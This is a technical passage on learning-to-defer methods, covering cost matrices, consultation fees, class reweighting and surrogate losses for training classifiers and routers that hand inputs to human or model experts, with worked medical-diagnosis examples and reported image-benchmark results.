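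With three or more classes, the method generally fails. In the X-ray example, a wrong answer on a pneumonia film costs 10 or 3 depending on the answer, so no single weight for pneumonia can represent both. Liu and Zhou show that for the method to work, the ratio of any two classes' weights must equal the ratio of the costs of mistaking each for the other. Ten classes give 45 such equations but only nine independent ratios to choose, so there is usually no solution. In that case, they split the problem into separate two-class problems.

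Meeting the condition isn't enough either. The X-ray costs satisfy it with weights of 1 for clear and 10 for each disease. On the films in the first table, those weights give an expected cost of about 2.94 for both the lung specialist and D, and 4.60 for answering "pneumonia". The router would therefore rate the two radiologists equally and choose either of them over the classifier. The true expected costs are 2.62 for the lung specialist, 1.36 for D and 1.45 for "pneumonia", so the router might well choose the option with the highest true cost. The condition puts the border between two classes in the right place when the other classes are ruled out, but on these films all three classes are possible.

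With a general cost matrix, training can still use weights if they are assigned to actions instead of classes. Mozannar and Sontag do this for one expert by listing the cost of all K + 1 actions on each training input and weighting each action by the highest of these costs minus its own. Suppose a film shows pneumonia and the expert called it "clear". If the actions "clear", "pneumonia", "fracture" and "defer" cost 10, 0, 3 and 10, their weights are 0, 10, 7 and 0. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the optimum of the resulting loss selects the action with the lowest expected cost, whatever the costs are.

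Some later methods apply flexible costs only to the experts. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) allows any bounded cost for deferring, including one that varies with the true class, but the classifier's own errors always cost 1. In the disease example, scaling the costs to fit the method's limits makes an expert's miss cost 1 and an expert's false alarm 0.1. A false alarm by the classifier would still cost 1, ten times what it should. The system would then answer "ill" itself only when the probability of illness is above about 95%, although the correct boundary is 60%. Between 60% and 95%, it would defer to B, which would increase expected harm even if B charged nothing.

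### Consultation prices after reweighting

A consultation price doesn't depend on the true class, so it has to be converted when the class probabilities are reweighted. Deferring to expert j costs E[w(Y)|x] · (1 − α̃_j(x)) + β_j. Dividing by the average weight shows that the system should defer to the best expert only if

α̃_j(x) − β_j / E[w(Y)|x] > max_y η̃_y(x)

where the best expert is the one with the largest left-hand side. The price is fixed in money, but the extra accuracy needed to justify it varies with the input. Suppose each expert charges 0.4, in units where a false alarm costs 1. For a patient with a 2% chance of disease, the average weight is 1.18 and the expert must beat the classifier by 0.34 on the reweighted scale. At a 20% chance of disease the requirement is 0.14, and at 90% it is 0.04. The same fee is easier to justify where errors are likely to be expensive.

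Using a constant threshold causes mistakes in both directions:

- If the system subtracts the full 0.4 from every reweighted utility, the patient with a 20% chance of disease stays with the classifier. The answer "ill" costs 0.80, while consulting B would cost 0.70 with the fee included.
- If the system divides the price by the largest weight and subtracts 0.04 everywhere, the patient with a 2% chance goes to A. That costs 0.52 with the fee included, while answering "healthy" costs 0.20.

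When training uses reweighted data, developers can convert the fee correctly by setting it to β_j/w(y) on each example. The fee of 0.4 then becomes 0.04 for ill patients and stays at 0.4 for healthy ones. Among patients with an original 20% chance of disease, 71.4% are ill after reweighting, so the average fee is 0.14, which matches the formula.

Montreuil and colleagues avoid the varying divisor in a class-weighted extension of their method. They train the classifier on the original data and multiply its estimated class probabilities by w(y)/W, where W is the largest weight. For each expert j, they train an estimator with a target of w(y)/W when the expert is right and 0 when the expert is wrong. The system then chooses the option with the largest value. For the patient with a 20% chance of disease, the values are 0.25 for B, 0.20 for "ill", 0.178 for A and 0.08 for "healthy", so the system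 defers to B.

These values don't add up to 1 and are not probabilities of being right, but they are all divided by the same constant, so the fee of 0.4 becomes 0.04 for every patient. Subtracting it lowers B's value to 0.21, which still exceeds the 0.20 for "ill", in agreement with the costs of 0.70 and 0.80. The subtraction works because both sides of the comparison use the same scale, unlike in the second mistake above. Montreuil and colleagues treat prices and class weights separately, but combining them takes only this subtraction.

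Their extension still uses one weight per true class, so it doesn't cover the X-ray matrix. A more general version of their method lets the expert's training target depend on the answer given, which would handle a full cost matrix for the expert. The classifier then needs only the class probabilities and the formula for R_k(x).

### Applying costs before or after training

Elkan recommends training on the data as collected and using the costs only when making decisions, because changing the mix of classes has little effect on two common learning methods. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so a new mix changes only its estimate of how common each class is. A decision tree grows in much the same way whatever the mix, but pruning, which simplifies the finished tree, does depend on it. When all classes but one are rare, standard pruning often leaves a tree that always predicts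 the common class, which is useless if missing a rare case is a serious error.

Applying the costs after training lets a hospital that has estimated the class posterior and the experts' confusion matrices change its costs without retraining anything. With Montreuil and colleagues' class-weighted version, the hospital could keep the classifier but would have to retrain the expert estimates, because their targets contain the weights.

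Like separate training of the classifier and router, this advice works less well for a limited classifier, and for the same reason. Training with the costs can change the direction of a straight decision boundary, whereas adjusting the threshold after fitting the boundary for accuracy can only shift it.

Cortes and colleagues object that resampling or reweighting makes the training distribution differ from the one the system will face. This is a serious objection in the case they discuss, where developers choose weights to compensate for rare classes. It is weaker when the weights are the actual costs of errors, because the average error on the reweighted data is then proportional to the cost the hospital wants to minimise. Resampling can still waste data, as when the sample of 1,000 patients shrinks to 280.

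### Where the costs come from

Costs usually come from people who know the application, and it is easy to write an inconsistent cost matrix. Elkan's example is a set of German loan applications published with costs of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would repay, and 0 for either correct decision. Refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the applicant is, so the two costs of refusing should be equal. The published matrix counts the lost profit of 1 as a cost of refusing but doesn't count the same profit as a gain from lending.

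Elkan shows the mistake by comparing two groups of four customers. In the first, each combination of customer and decision occurs once, and the bank loses 4. In the second, all four customers receive loans and repay them, and the bank gains 4. The difference is 8, but the published matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6. The bank should still lend when the chance of default is below one in six, because both ways of accounting give the same gap between the right and wrong decision for each type of customer. But anyone who uses the published matrix to compare costs between groups with different shares of defaulters will get the wrong difference. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, uses the same loan data to demonstrate how to tune a threshold to given gains and costs.

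Some costs vary within a class. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it, and refusing a payment gains $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment when the chance of fraud is above 3.8%, but a $100 payment only when the chance is above 15.5%. The rule for C(y, k) still works if each payment has its own cost matrix, calculated from its amount.

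A bank knows the amount of a payment when it makes its decision. Liu and Zhou describe a charity appeal in which the charity doesn't know how much a person will give when it decides whether to send them a letter. Each letter costs $0.68, and recipients may give nothing, about $5 or more than $100. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001), Elkan points out that both the costs and the probabilities are unknown for new cases of this kind, so a system has to learn to estimate both.

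Weights can also come from class frequencies. Balanced error, a common measure, weights each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. With the earlier mix of 80% clear films, 15% pneumonia and 5% fractures, an error on a fracture counts 16 times as much as one on a clear film and three times as much as one on pneumonia. Those ratios depend only on how rare the conditions are, not on how much harm a miss does. Montreuil and colleagues show that their weighted rule can minimise balanced error, but they assume that the weights are known and don't analyse the effect of estimating them.

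### What happens when the costs are wrong

Liu and Zhou note that a precise cost may be unavailable because outcomes are random, information is private, models of risk differ, experts disagree, or conditions change. But an exact figure often isn't necessary. For the patient with a 20% chance of disease, B is the best choice whenever a miss is between 2.04 and 60 times as costly as a false alarm, so doctors can agree to consult B even if one puts the ratio at 5 and another at 50.

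An error in the ratio can raise the expected cost substantially if it crosses a boundary. If the true ratio is 10 but the hospital uses 2, the system sends this patient to A and the expected cost rises from 0.30 to 1.016. Small errors near a boundary raise it only slightly. If the true ratio is 2.5 and the hospital uses 2, the system again chooses A, but the expected cost rises only from 0.225 to 0.266. If every entry in the cost matrix is within δ of its true value, the chosen option has an expected cost at most 2δ above that of the best one, the same factor of two as for errors in estimated probabilities.

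When experts can give only a range for the cost of a miss, Liu and Zhou's method for two classes trains a classifier against the highest cost in the range while also keeping down the cost at the midpoint. Training against the highest cost protects against underestimating the harm, and including the midpoint keeps the classifier from focusing only on a value that may be far from the true cost. They developed the method for a classifier alone. For deferral, a simpler first step is to compute the best option at both ends of the range. If the same option is best at both ends, it is best throughout the range, because each option's expected cost is linear in the cost of a miss.

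Errors in the class probabilities have the same kind of effect, since the rule multiplies costs by probabilities. Overstating the odds of disease by a factor of two changes the decision exactly as doubling the cost of a miss would. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers usually rank cases correctly but tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and recommends setting their threshold by experiment. With more than two classes, there is no single threshold to adjust. O'Brien, Gupta and Gray studied how systematic errors in the probabilities interact with the cost matrix in that case, and tested five ways of transforming the matrix.

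Probabilities that are accurate in one setting can be wrong in another. Suppose a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease lends its system to a clinic where 2% do, and that ill patients look the same in both places, as do healthy patients. Elkan's formula for a new base rate multiplies each patient's odds of disease by the ratio of the clinic's overall odds to the hospital's, which is about 0.08. If the system gives a patient a 65% chance of disease, the true chance at the clinic is about 13%. With a miss costing 10, the uncorrected system predicts "ill" at a true expected cost of 0.87, while deferring to B would cost 0.28.

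## Losses for training the classifier and the router

The optimal rules compare expected costs, which a developer can only estimate from a sample. Standard training methods can't adjust the classifier and the router to minimize the system cost on that sample.

### Why training needs a surrogate loss

Gradient descent trains a neural network by changing its parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The system cost doesn't provide such a direction, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves it unchanged. Suppose a network scores "pneumonia" at 2.0 and deferring at 1.5 on an X-ray that only the expert reads correctly. Raising the deferral score to 1.6 brings the system closer to deferring, but it still answers "pneumonia", so the cost stays the same. The cost doesn't change until the deferral score passes 2.0, when it drops all at once.

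Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, which changes smoothly with the scores. The loss is Bayes-consistent if, whenever the average surrogate loss of a sequence of models approaches its lowest possible value, their system cost does too. Both lowest values are taken over all functions of x, including those that no practical network can represent. Developers therefore can't infer from Bayes-consistency how much data is enough, whether training will reach the minimum, or what a restricted model will do.

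A plausible surrogate loss can train a system to choose the wrong expert, however much data it has. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose an expert and also decide whether to buy extra information for that expert, such as a second scan. In one example, expert 1 has a cost of 0.10 without the extra information and 0.90 with it, while expert 2 has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is expert 1 without the extra information. A natural surrogate multiplies a smooth loss for the choice of expert by a smooth loss for the purchase. With exponential losses, the lowest value that each expert can reach is twice the square root of the product of its two costs, which is 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2. Training therefore selects expert 2, because the high cost of expert 1 with extra information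 counts against it even though the system would never buy that information.

### Deferral as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag avoid multiplying losses by treating deferral as one more class. With one expert, the network gives a score g_a to each of K + 1 actions, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

q_a = exp(g_a) / Σ_b exp(g_b)

The system takes the action with the largest share. If c(a) is the cost of action a on a training example, the loss is

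−Σ_a (max_b c(b) − c(a)) · log q_a

The bracket is the action's weight, as introduced earlier for general costs.

To find the optimum, fix an input x and let W_a be the average weight of action a over the possible true classes and expert answers. The derivative of the average loss with respect to g_a is q_a · Σ_b W_b − W_a. Setting it to zero gives

q_a = W_a / Σ_b W_b

For any cost matrix, the largest cost on an example is the same for every action, so the action with the largest W_a has the lowest expected cost.

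For the films with a posterior of 10% clear, 45% pneumonia and 45% fracture, and with radiologist D as the only expert, the largest cost is 1 if the film is clear and 10 otherwise, or 9.1 on average. Subtracting each option's expected cost from 9.1 gives weights of 0.10 for "clear", 7.65 for each disease and 7.74 for deferring. The optimal shares are therefore 0.4% for "clear", 33.1% for each disease and 33.4% for deferring, so the system defers. If the lung specialist were the expert instead, the weight for deferring would be 6.48 and the system would name a disease itself. Because the costs in this example are large compared with the differences between the good options, the network has to learn a gap of less than half a percentage point between deferring to D and naming a disease.

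Under zero-one cost, the true class always has weight 1, deferring has weight 1 if the expert is right, and all other weights are zero. Writing d for the share of deferring, the loss becomes

−log q_y − 1{m = y} · log d

and its optimal shares are η_k/(1 + α) for class k and α/(1 + α) for deferring. The loss is convex in the scores, and using it requires only one extra output on an existing network.

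Mozannar and Sontag also let developers reduce the weight of the first term on examples that the expert gets right. Setting this weight to zero gave joint training its advantage in their simulations, but the loss is then no longer Bayes-consistent. Suppose two classes have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the expert is right 60% of the time on each. With the weight at zero, only examples that the expert gets wrong add weight to the classes, so the classes have average weights of 0.28 and 0.12, and deferring has 0.60. The system defers because that option has the largest weight, even though the classifier would be right 70% of the time by predicting the first class.

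### Adding more experts

Verma and colleagues extended the zero-one loss to J experts by adding a term for every expert who is right:

−log q_y − Σ_j 1{m_j = y} · log d_j

where d_j is the share of deferring to expert j, and all K + J shares add up to 1. If U is the sum of the expert utilities at x, the optimal shares are η_k/(1 + U) and α_j/(1 + U). All of them have the same divisor, so the largest share still belongs to the best option.

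Mao and colleagues derived a more general version in 2023 by rewriting the system cost. Let c_j be the cost of deferring to expert j on a training example, and let any wrong answer from the classifier cost 1. The cost of action a is then

1{a ≠ y} + Σ_j (1 − c_j) · 1{a ≠ defer to j} − Σ_j (1 − c_j)

With one expert and c_1 = 0.3, for example, this gives 0 for the true class, 1 for a wrong class and 1 + 0 − 0.7 = 0.3 for deferring. The last sum is the same for every action, so training can ignore it. Replacing each remaining indicator with an ordinary classification loss ℓ over the K + J actions gives

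ℓ(y) + Σ_j (1 − c_j) · ℓ(defer to j)

This is the additive loss. It becomes Verma and colleagues' version with the logarithmic loss and c_j = 1{m_j ≠ y}. The derivation requires costs between 0 and 1, because a cost above 1 would make the weight 1 − c_j negative.

Mao and colleagues also proved bounds relating the surrogate loss to the system cost. For the logarithmic version with unrestricted models, if the surrogate loss is within ε of its minimum, the system cost is within √2 · (J + 1) · √ε of its minimum, where J is the number of experts. The guarantee therefore weakens as experts are added.

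### Why the softmax estimates have no upper limit

A developer who wants to know how often an expert is right has to remove the common divisor from the shares. At the optimum, the class shares add up to 1/(1 + U), so

α_j = d_j / (1 − Σ_i d_i)

A real network's shares are only approximately optimal, so this ratio can exceed 1. Suppose two experts have utilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The optimal shares are 0.36 and 0.24, which leaves 0.40 for the classes. If the network overstates expert 1's share as 0.46 and the classes' share falls to 0.30, the estimates become 0.46/0.30 = 1.53 for expert 1 and 0.24/0.30 = 0.80 for expert 2. The first cannot be a probability, and the second is 0.20 too high even though expert 2's share is correct.

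Dividing all the shares by the same number doesn't change their order, so when training already includes all the costs, these errors don't affect which expert the system chooses. The errors matter when a hospital adds a fee after training, limits the number of referrals, or tells a doctor how reliable a colleague is likely to be.

Verma and colleagues tested the effect on CIFAR-10 with four simulated experts. One always guessed. Across the runs, they raised the accuracy of the other three on the first five classes from 20% to 95%. With the softmax loss, the error in the estimate for the guessing expert rose almost in step with the others' accuracy, although the guessing expert never changed.

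Their alternative is the one-versus-all loss, which turns the problem into K + J separate yes-or-no questions. With φ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), and with g_k and s_j as the scores for class k and expert j, it is

φ(g_y) + Σ_{k≠y} φ(−g_k) + Σ_j [1{m_j = y} · φ(s_j) + 1{m_j ≠ y} · φ(−s_j)]

At the optimum, 1/(1 + e^(−s_j)) equals α_j, and the same transformation of g_k gives η_k. Every estimate lies between 0 and 1, and an error in one expert's score doesn't alter the estimate for another. In the test with the guessing expert, the one-versus-all estimate stayed accurate. But better estimates didn't always lead to better decisions. When Verma and colleagues trained systems with identical copies of one specialist, one-versus-all had a lower estimation error than softmax (2% against 4.5%), but the softmax system was more accurate with 20 copies. Because the questions are separate, the class probabilities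 also don't have to add up to 1. They could be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, for example.

*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) traces the unbounded estimates to a different cause, a base loss ℓ that treats all K + 1 actions symmetrically. It proves that any additive loss built on such an ℓ has the problem, with or without softmax. The class probabilities must add up to 1, while the expert's utility can be anything from 0 to 1 regardless of them, so a symmetric loss can't represent both directly. Capping the estimates at 1 removes the impossible values, but the capped estimates are overconfident.

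Their asymmetric softmax, for one expert, applies the ordinary softmax to the K class scores alone. If S is the sum of exp(g_k) over the classes, T is the largest of those terms and e is the exponential of the deferral score, it estimates the expert's utility as

e / (e + S − T)

This estimate can't exceed 1, because S is at least as large as T. Subtracting T also makes the estimate larger than the top class probability, T/S, exactly when e is larger than T, so the system can still choose the highest score. If the class terms are 3, 2 and 1 and the deferral term is 4, the top class has probability 0.50 and the expert's estimated utility is 4/7, or about 0.57, so the system defers.

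The training loss adds the cross-entropy for the true class to a binary loss for whether the expert was right. Minimizing it recovers η and α exactly. Cao and colleagues also proved that if the loss is within ε of its minimum, the system's error and the classifier's own error are each within √(2ε) of their minimums. Guaranteeing an error within one percentage point of the best would require an ε of 0.00005, so the bound is too loose to predict accuracy in practice. Unlike Bayes-consistency alone, however, the bound also covers the classifier on inputs that the system would normally defer.

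### Training together or in two stages

All of these losses can train the classifier and the router together. Mao's thesis also describes a two-stage approach, which Mao and three co-authors published in 2023. Developers train the classifier with ordinary cross-entropy, freeze it, and then train only the router, treating the classifier as one more expert.

The argument for joint training is that a classifier with limited capacity or data should concentrate on the inputs it will keep. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol et al., 2026) extends this argument to systems that train several classifiers of different sizes. Its loss multiplies each classifier's training loss, including a fee for running it, by the router's current probability of choosing that classifier. An input that the router has a 5% chance of sending to a classifier therefore has little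 influence on what that classifier learns.

Two-stage training is often more practical. Retraining a large language model to suit a new expert can be prohibitively expensive, while a router can be small. Only the second stage needs expert answers, and changing the pool of experts doesn't affect the classifier. The main drawback is that the guarantees are relative to the frozen classifier, so the router can avoid the classifier's mistakes by deferring but can't correct the classifier itself. Some losses, including the decoupled loss of Montreuil and colleagues, allow either approach.

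A classifier that has specialised may also perform badly when an expert is absent. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* points out that standard training assumes a fixed pool of experts. In the earlier example with 700 and 300 inputs, suppose the expert is available for a fraction p of the inputs, chosen at random. The percentage accuracy is 63.5 + 35p with the line fitted to the smaller group and 67 + 21p with the line fitted to all inputs. The specialised classifier is therefore better if the expert is available more than a quarter of the time.

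The choice of loss can matter far more than that. Cao and colleagues trained each system's classifier and router jointly on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The expert was right 94% of the time on 60 classes and guessed on the rest. The researchers then limited how many images each system could defer.

| Loss | Error with no limit | Coverage with no limit | Error when deferring at most 10% |
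|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.7% | 40.3% | 59.4% |
| One-versus-all | 19.6% | 70.4% | 31.9% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 19.3% | 84.7% | 22.9% |

With unlimited access to the expert, the three systems are about equally accurate. When access is limited, the softmax system's classifier has to label about half of all images that it would normally defer, and it gets most of them wrong, which is an extreme case of classifier underfitting.

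High coverage, which Cao and colleagues treat as a strength, here also means that the system underuses a good expert. In a version of the test with only 20 expert classes, the asymmetric system answered 98% of images itself and had an error of 24.5%, roughly what a classifier achieves alone. If the system sent every image from the 60 expert classes to the expert and kept that error rate on the rest, its total error would be about 13%. No router can recognise those classes perfectly, but deferring only 15% of images leaves much of the expert's knowledge unused.

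### Post-hoc methods from 2026

Post-hoc methods add deferral to a classifier that is already in use. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* introduces a way to learn when a frozen classifier should defer to one expert. With this method, developers can change the deferral rate without retraining.

The method is based on two hypothetical reweighted copies of the data, one favouring inputs the classifier handles well and the other favouring inputs the expert handles well. In the first copy, each example has weight exp(−ℓ/γ), where ℓ is the classifier's loss on that example and γ controls the strength of the reweighting. In the second, the weight depends on the expert's loss. Training fits a score for how many times more likely an input is in the first copy than in the second. The system defers when this ratio falls below a threshold, and moving the threshold changes the deferral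 rate.

There are two versions, which can rank inputs differently. One averages the loss at each input before taking the exponential, and its ranking matches the optimal rule. The other takes the exponential first and is easier to train. Under zero-one cost with γ = 1, this second version gives a source with probability p of being right an average weight of p + 0.37(1 − p). Suppose the classifier and the expert are right with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4 on one film, and 0.7 and 0.9 on another. Deferring either film prevents 0.2 errors on average, so the optimal rule ranks them equally. In the second version, the ratio of the classifier's weight to the expert's is about 0.80 for the first film and 0.86 for the second, apart from a common factor, so it defers the first film sooner. When consultations are limited or add to the total cost, its ranking can therefore differ from the one that minimises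 that cost.

Montreuil and colleagues' 2026 paper on expert advice also keeps the experts fixed, but uses one of them as a reference. The method estimates the reference's error rate, and each other option's error rate both when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If an option errs 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% when it is wrong, and the reference is wrong 20% of the time, the option's overall error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. The system adds any fees to each option's error and picks the option with the lowest total. The method doesn't require the experts' errors to be independent.

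### When a perfect system exists

Bayes-consistency concerns unrestricted models, but in training, the model is chosen from a restricted class, such as linear models or networks of a certain size. Realizable consistency guarantees that if some model in that class has zero system cost, then every model in the class that minimises the surrogate loss does too. Neither property implies the other.

The softmax and one-versus-all losses are Bayes-consistent but not realizable-consistent. Suppose an expert is right on a film and the system confidently defers, with a share of 0.99 for deferring and 0.01 for the true class. The system cost is zero, but the softmax loss is −log 0.01 − log 0.99, or about 4.6. The loss on this film is lowest, at about 1.4, when both shares are 0.5. Training therefore keeps pushing the classifier to fit films that the expert already reads correctly, and a limited classifier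 may lose accuracy on films that no expert can read.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, solve this by adding the two shares together before applying the penalty. Their joint loss is

(1 − J + Σ_j c_j) · Ψ(q_y) + Σ_j (1 − c_j) · Ψ(q_y + d_j)

where Ψ is a decreasing function. When exactly one expert is right and costs are zero-one, this reduces to Ψ(q_y + d_j) for that expert. With Ψ(u) = 1 − u, the confident deferral above then has a loss of zero.

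For this linear choice of Ψ, the whole loss simplifies to

1 − q_y − Σ_j (1 − c_j) · d_j

which is the average cost of a system that picks its action at random, using the shares as probabilities. This explains both of its guarantees. If a perfect model exists, multiplying its scores by a large constant moves nearly all of the share to its chosen action, which brings the loss close to zero. That is why Mao and colleagues assume a model class that is closed under scaling, as linear models and many neural networks are. For Bayes-consistency, the action with the largest share must have a share of at least 1/(K + J). If its expected cost is δ above the best, the loss is therefore at least δ/(K + J) above its minimum. With ten classes and two experts, the system cost can exceed its minimum by at most 12 times as much as the loss does.

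Realizable consistency with several experts also requires Ψ(u) to approach 1 as u approaches 0, which rules out Ψ(u) = −log u. If two experts are right on the same input, the first weight in the loss is −1. With the logarithm, the loss could then fall without limit as the share of the true class approached zero, so training would favour models that reject the correct answer.

Montreuil and colleagues note in their paper on the decoupled loss that the linear version depends only on the total share of the correct actions and does not rank them. At its optimum, the best action gets the entire share. If that action is to defer to an expert who is unavailable, the scores can't be used to choose a replacement, whereas the softmax, one-versus-all and asymmetric losses still rank the remaining options.

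For two-stage training, Mao and colleagues count the frozen classifier among n experts and use

Σ_j (Σ_{i≠j} c_i − n + 2) · Ψ(d_j)

Earlier two-stage losses were realizable-consistent only when each expert's cost was constant. This loss is realizable-consistent when the costs are classification errors, but the proof assumes that at most one expert is right on each input. That is a severe restriction, because a good classifier and a specialist will often both be right. If two of three experts are right, the weights are 0 for both of them and −1 for the one who is wrong, and the logarithmic version of the loss has no minimum.

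### Tests with class specialists

Mao and colleagues compared their joint loss with two earlier ones on four image datasets. They used two specialists, one always right on the first 30% of classes and the other always right on the next 30%. Each specialist predicts only classes from its own range, so it is always wrong on the others. The table compares the linear version of their joint loss with the more accurate earlier loss on each dataset.

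| Dataset | Accuracy, earlier loss | Accuracy, new loss | Coverage, earlier loss | Coverage, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.98% | 92.21% | 66.6% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.93% | 65.39% | 49.2% | 34.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.91% | 96.08% | 64.7% | 27.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.89% | 51.13% | 45.6% | 21.7% |

The accuracy gains are about as large as the variation between training runs, and Mao and colleagues don't claim an advantage on such data. The difference in coverage is much larger. On CIFAR-10, the new system sends 30.5% and 30.8% of images to the two specialists, almost exactly the share of images in their classes. The earlier system keeps many images that its classifier can also recognise.

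These two policies are about equally good if consultations cost nothing. Per 100 CIFAR-10 images, the new system makes about 28 more consultations and 0.23 fewer errors than the earlier one. If each consultation costs more than about 0.8% of the cost of an error, the earlier system has the lower total cost. Developers can include a consultation cost in c_j during training, which would change how often the new system defers, but these tests used only the experts' errors as costs.

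To test the two-stage loss, Mao and colleagues added a third specialist for the remaining 40% of classes. Exactly one specialist is then right on every image, so the experiment satisfies the proof's assumption by design. Accuracy was 0.17 to 0.81 percentage points higher than with the earlier two-stage loss. The assumption fails when experts have overlapping specialties, a case they leave to future work.

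The losses differed most clearly on artificial data for which a perfect linear system exists. Mao and colleagues picked a linear system at random and generated labels that its classifier always got right on the inputs the system didn't defer. Each expert was right only on the inputs the system deferred to them. As the training sample grew, two versions of the new loss approached 100% accuracy, while both earlier losses levelled off well below that. Real data rarely allows zero error, so this result confirms the theory but doesn't show how much the property helps in practice.

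### Which costs each loss accepts

A hospital with unequal costs can't use all of these losses as they stand.

| Loss | What it estimates at its optimum | Costs it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class with cost weights | Each action's average weight, as a share of the total | Any costs, for both the classifier and the expert |
| Softmax for several experts | η_k and α_j, divided by 1 + U | Zero-one only |
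| Additive loss with logarithm | η_k and 1 minus each expert's expected cost, as shares of the total | Expert costs c_j(x, y) from 0 to 1; classifier errors cost 1 |
| One-versus-all | η_k and α_j | Zero-one only |
| Asymmetric softmax | η_k and α_j | Zero-one only |
| 2025 joint loss, linear version | The best action | Expert costs c_j(x, y); classifier errors cost 1 |
| 2025 two-stage loss with logarithm | A ranking of the experts by expected cost | Costs that keep every weight non-negative |
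| Density ratio | How well the classifier does compared with the expert | Any task loss; exact consistency result for zero-one |
| Joint loss for several classifiers | The best classifier and its answer | Zero-one errors plus a fixed fee per classifier |

The one-versus-all and asymmetric losses depend on whether each expert was right, but not on which wrong answer an expert gave. A hospital could still apply class weights by resampling complete records. For the X-ray costs, where calling a fracture "clear" is much worse than calling it "pneumonia", the hospital would also need each expert's confusion matrix.

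Two-stage training can handle these costs directly. In their paper on expert advice, Montreuil and colleagues use a standard router loss with weights C₀ − c_j, where C₀ is an upper limit on any option's total cost:

−Σ_j (C₀ − c_j) · log d_j

The costs don't have to lie between 0 and 1, and they can include fees. The classifier's own mistakes also carry their true costs, because the router treats it as another expert. Suppose a film shows pneumonia, the frozen classifier and the lung specialist both identify it, and the bone specialist answers "clear". With a fee of 0.5 for each specialist, the costs are 0, 0.5 and 10.5. Setting C₀ to 10.5 gives weights of 10.5, 10 and 0. If C₀ were 100, the weights would be 100, 99.5 and 89.5. The best expert would still have the largest optimal share, but the shares would be much closer together, and the router would find the differences harder to learn.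 C₀ should therefore be no larger than necessary.

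## Why adding specialists can make the system worse

Adding an expert can't raise the lowest achievable error, but it can raise the error of the system that developers train. The main cause is classifier underfitting, which often reduces the classifier's accuracy even on its own training data. A penalty for consulting the expert can cause underfitting when there is only one expert, but with many experts it can happen even without a penalty.

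### A consultation price flattens the training target

In *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) found the problem in the extra-class loss, which weights each action by the highest possible cost minus its own. If an error costs 1 and asking the expert costs β, the highest possible cost is 1 + β, for asking an expert who turns out to be wrong. Predicting a wrong class costs only 1, so its weight is β instead of 0. Training therefore rewards the network slightly for every wrong class, an effect called label smoothing.

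On inputs that the expert always gets wrong, the optimal share for class k is

(η_k + β) / (1 + K · β)

Suppose the most likely class has probability 0.8 and the runner-up has 0.1.

| Setting | Share of most likely class | Share of runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| No price | 80% | 10% |
| Price of 0.2, 10 classes | 33.3% | 10% |
| Price of 0.2, 100 classes | 4.8% | 1.4% |

The most likely class still has the largest share, so the loss remains Bayes-consistent. But a network trained on limited data can easily rank two classes in the wrong order when their targets differ by about three percentage points.

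Narasimhan and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-100 with a small network that could defer to a larger one. As they raised the price from 0 to 1, the small network's accuracy fell substantially, even on its own training images. Their *Supplementary material for "Post-hoc estimators for learning to defer to an expert"* reports the same problem with the one-versus-all loss and a milder version on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. The problem disappeared when deferring had a constant cost of at most 1, as in classification with a reject option. The highest possible cost is then 1, so wrong classes get no weight.

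Mozannar and Sontag's original loss uses the highest cost on each example instead of one limit for all examples. This removes the smoothing on examples where the expert is right. With a specialist, the remaining smoothing falls mostly on classes outside the specialty, which the classifier has to handle itself.

Narasimhan and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which train the classifier as if consultations were free and bring in the price afterwards:

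- **Correcting the threshold.** One network estimates the class probabilities and the expert's error rate. The system applies the optimal rule to these estimates with the price included, so a hospital can change the price without retraining. The network's loss is a hybrid that adds ordinary cross-entropy for the classes to a separate yes-or-no loss for whether the expert is right.
- **Retraining the deferral score.** Developers freeze the classifier and train only the score for deferring. Each classifier error pushes this score up, and the expert's cost, including the price, pushes it down. The price can't affect the classifier.

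They tested both remedies with specialist networks trained on only half the classes of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, or on only the dogs in ImageNet. Both remedies beat the earlier loss functions at most deferral rates, especially when the system deferred few images. When the penalty for deferring was high, the earlier loss functions did much worse than an ordinary classifier that never deferred. The remedies still depend on a good classifier. On an artificial problem where the classifier had to be linear, correcting the threshold worked less well than retraining the deferral score, because a linear model couldn't estimate the class probabilities reliably.

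### More experts have a similar effect without a price

The additive cross-entropy loss divides each class probability by 1 + Σ_j α_j(x), so every added expert shrinks the optimal class shares. Montreuil and colleagues give an example with two classes, whose probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and an expert who is right 90% of the time. The optimal shares are 31.6% and 21.1% for the classes and 47.4% for deferring. Adding three exact copies of the expert doesn't change the best decision, but it reduces the class shares to 13.0% and 8.7% and the gap between them from 10.5 percentage points to 4.3.

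Liu and colleagues attribute underfitting with several experts to this flattening, but it can't fully explain the problem. The difference between two classes' softmax scores depends only on the ratio of their shares, and the first class still has 1.5 times the share of the second. Adding experts therefore doesn't change the ideal score differences between classes, whereas a consultation price reduces them.

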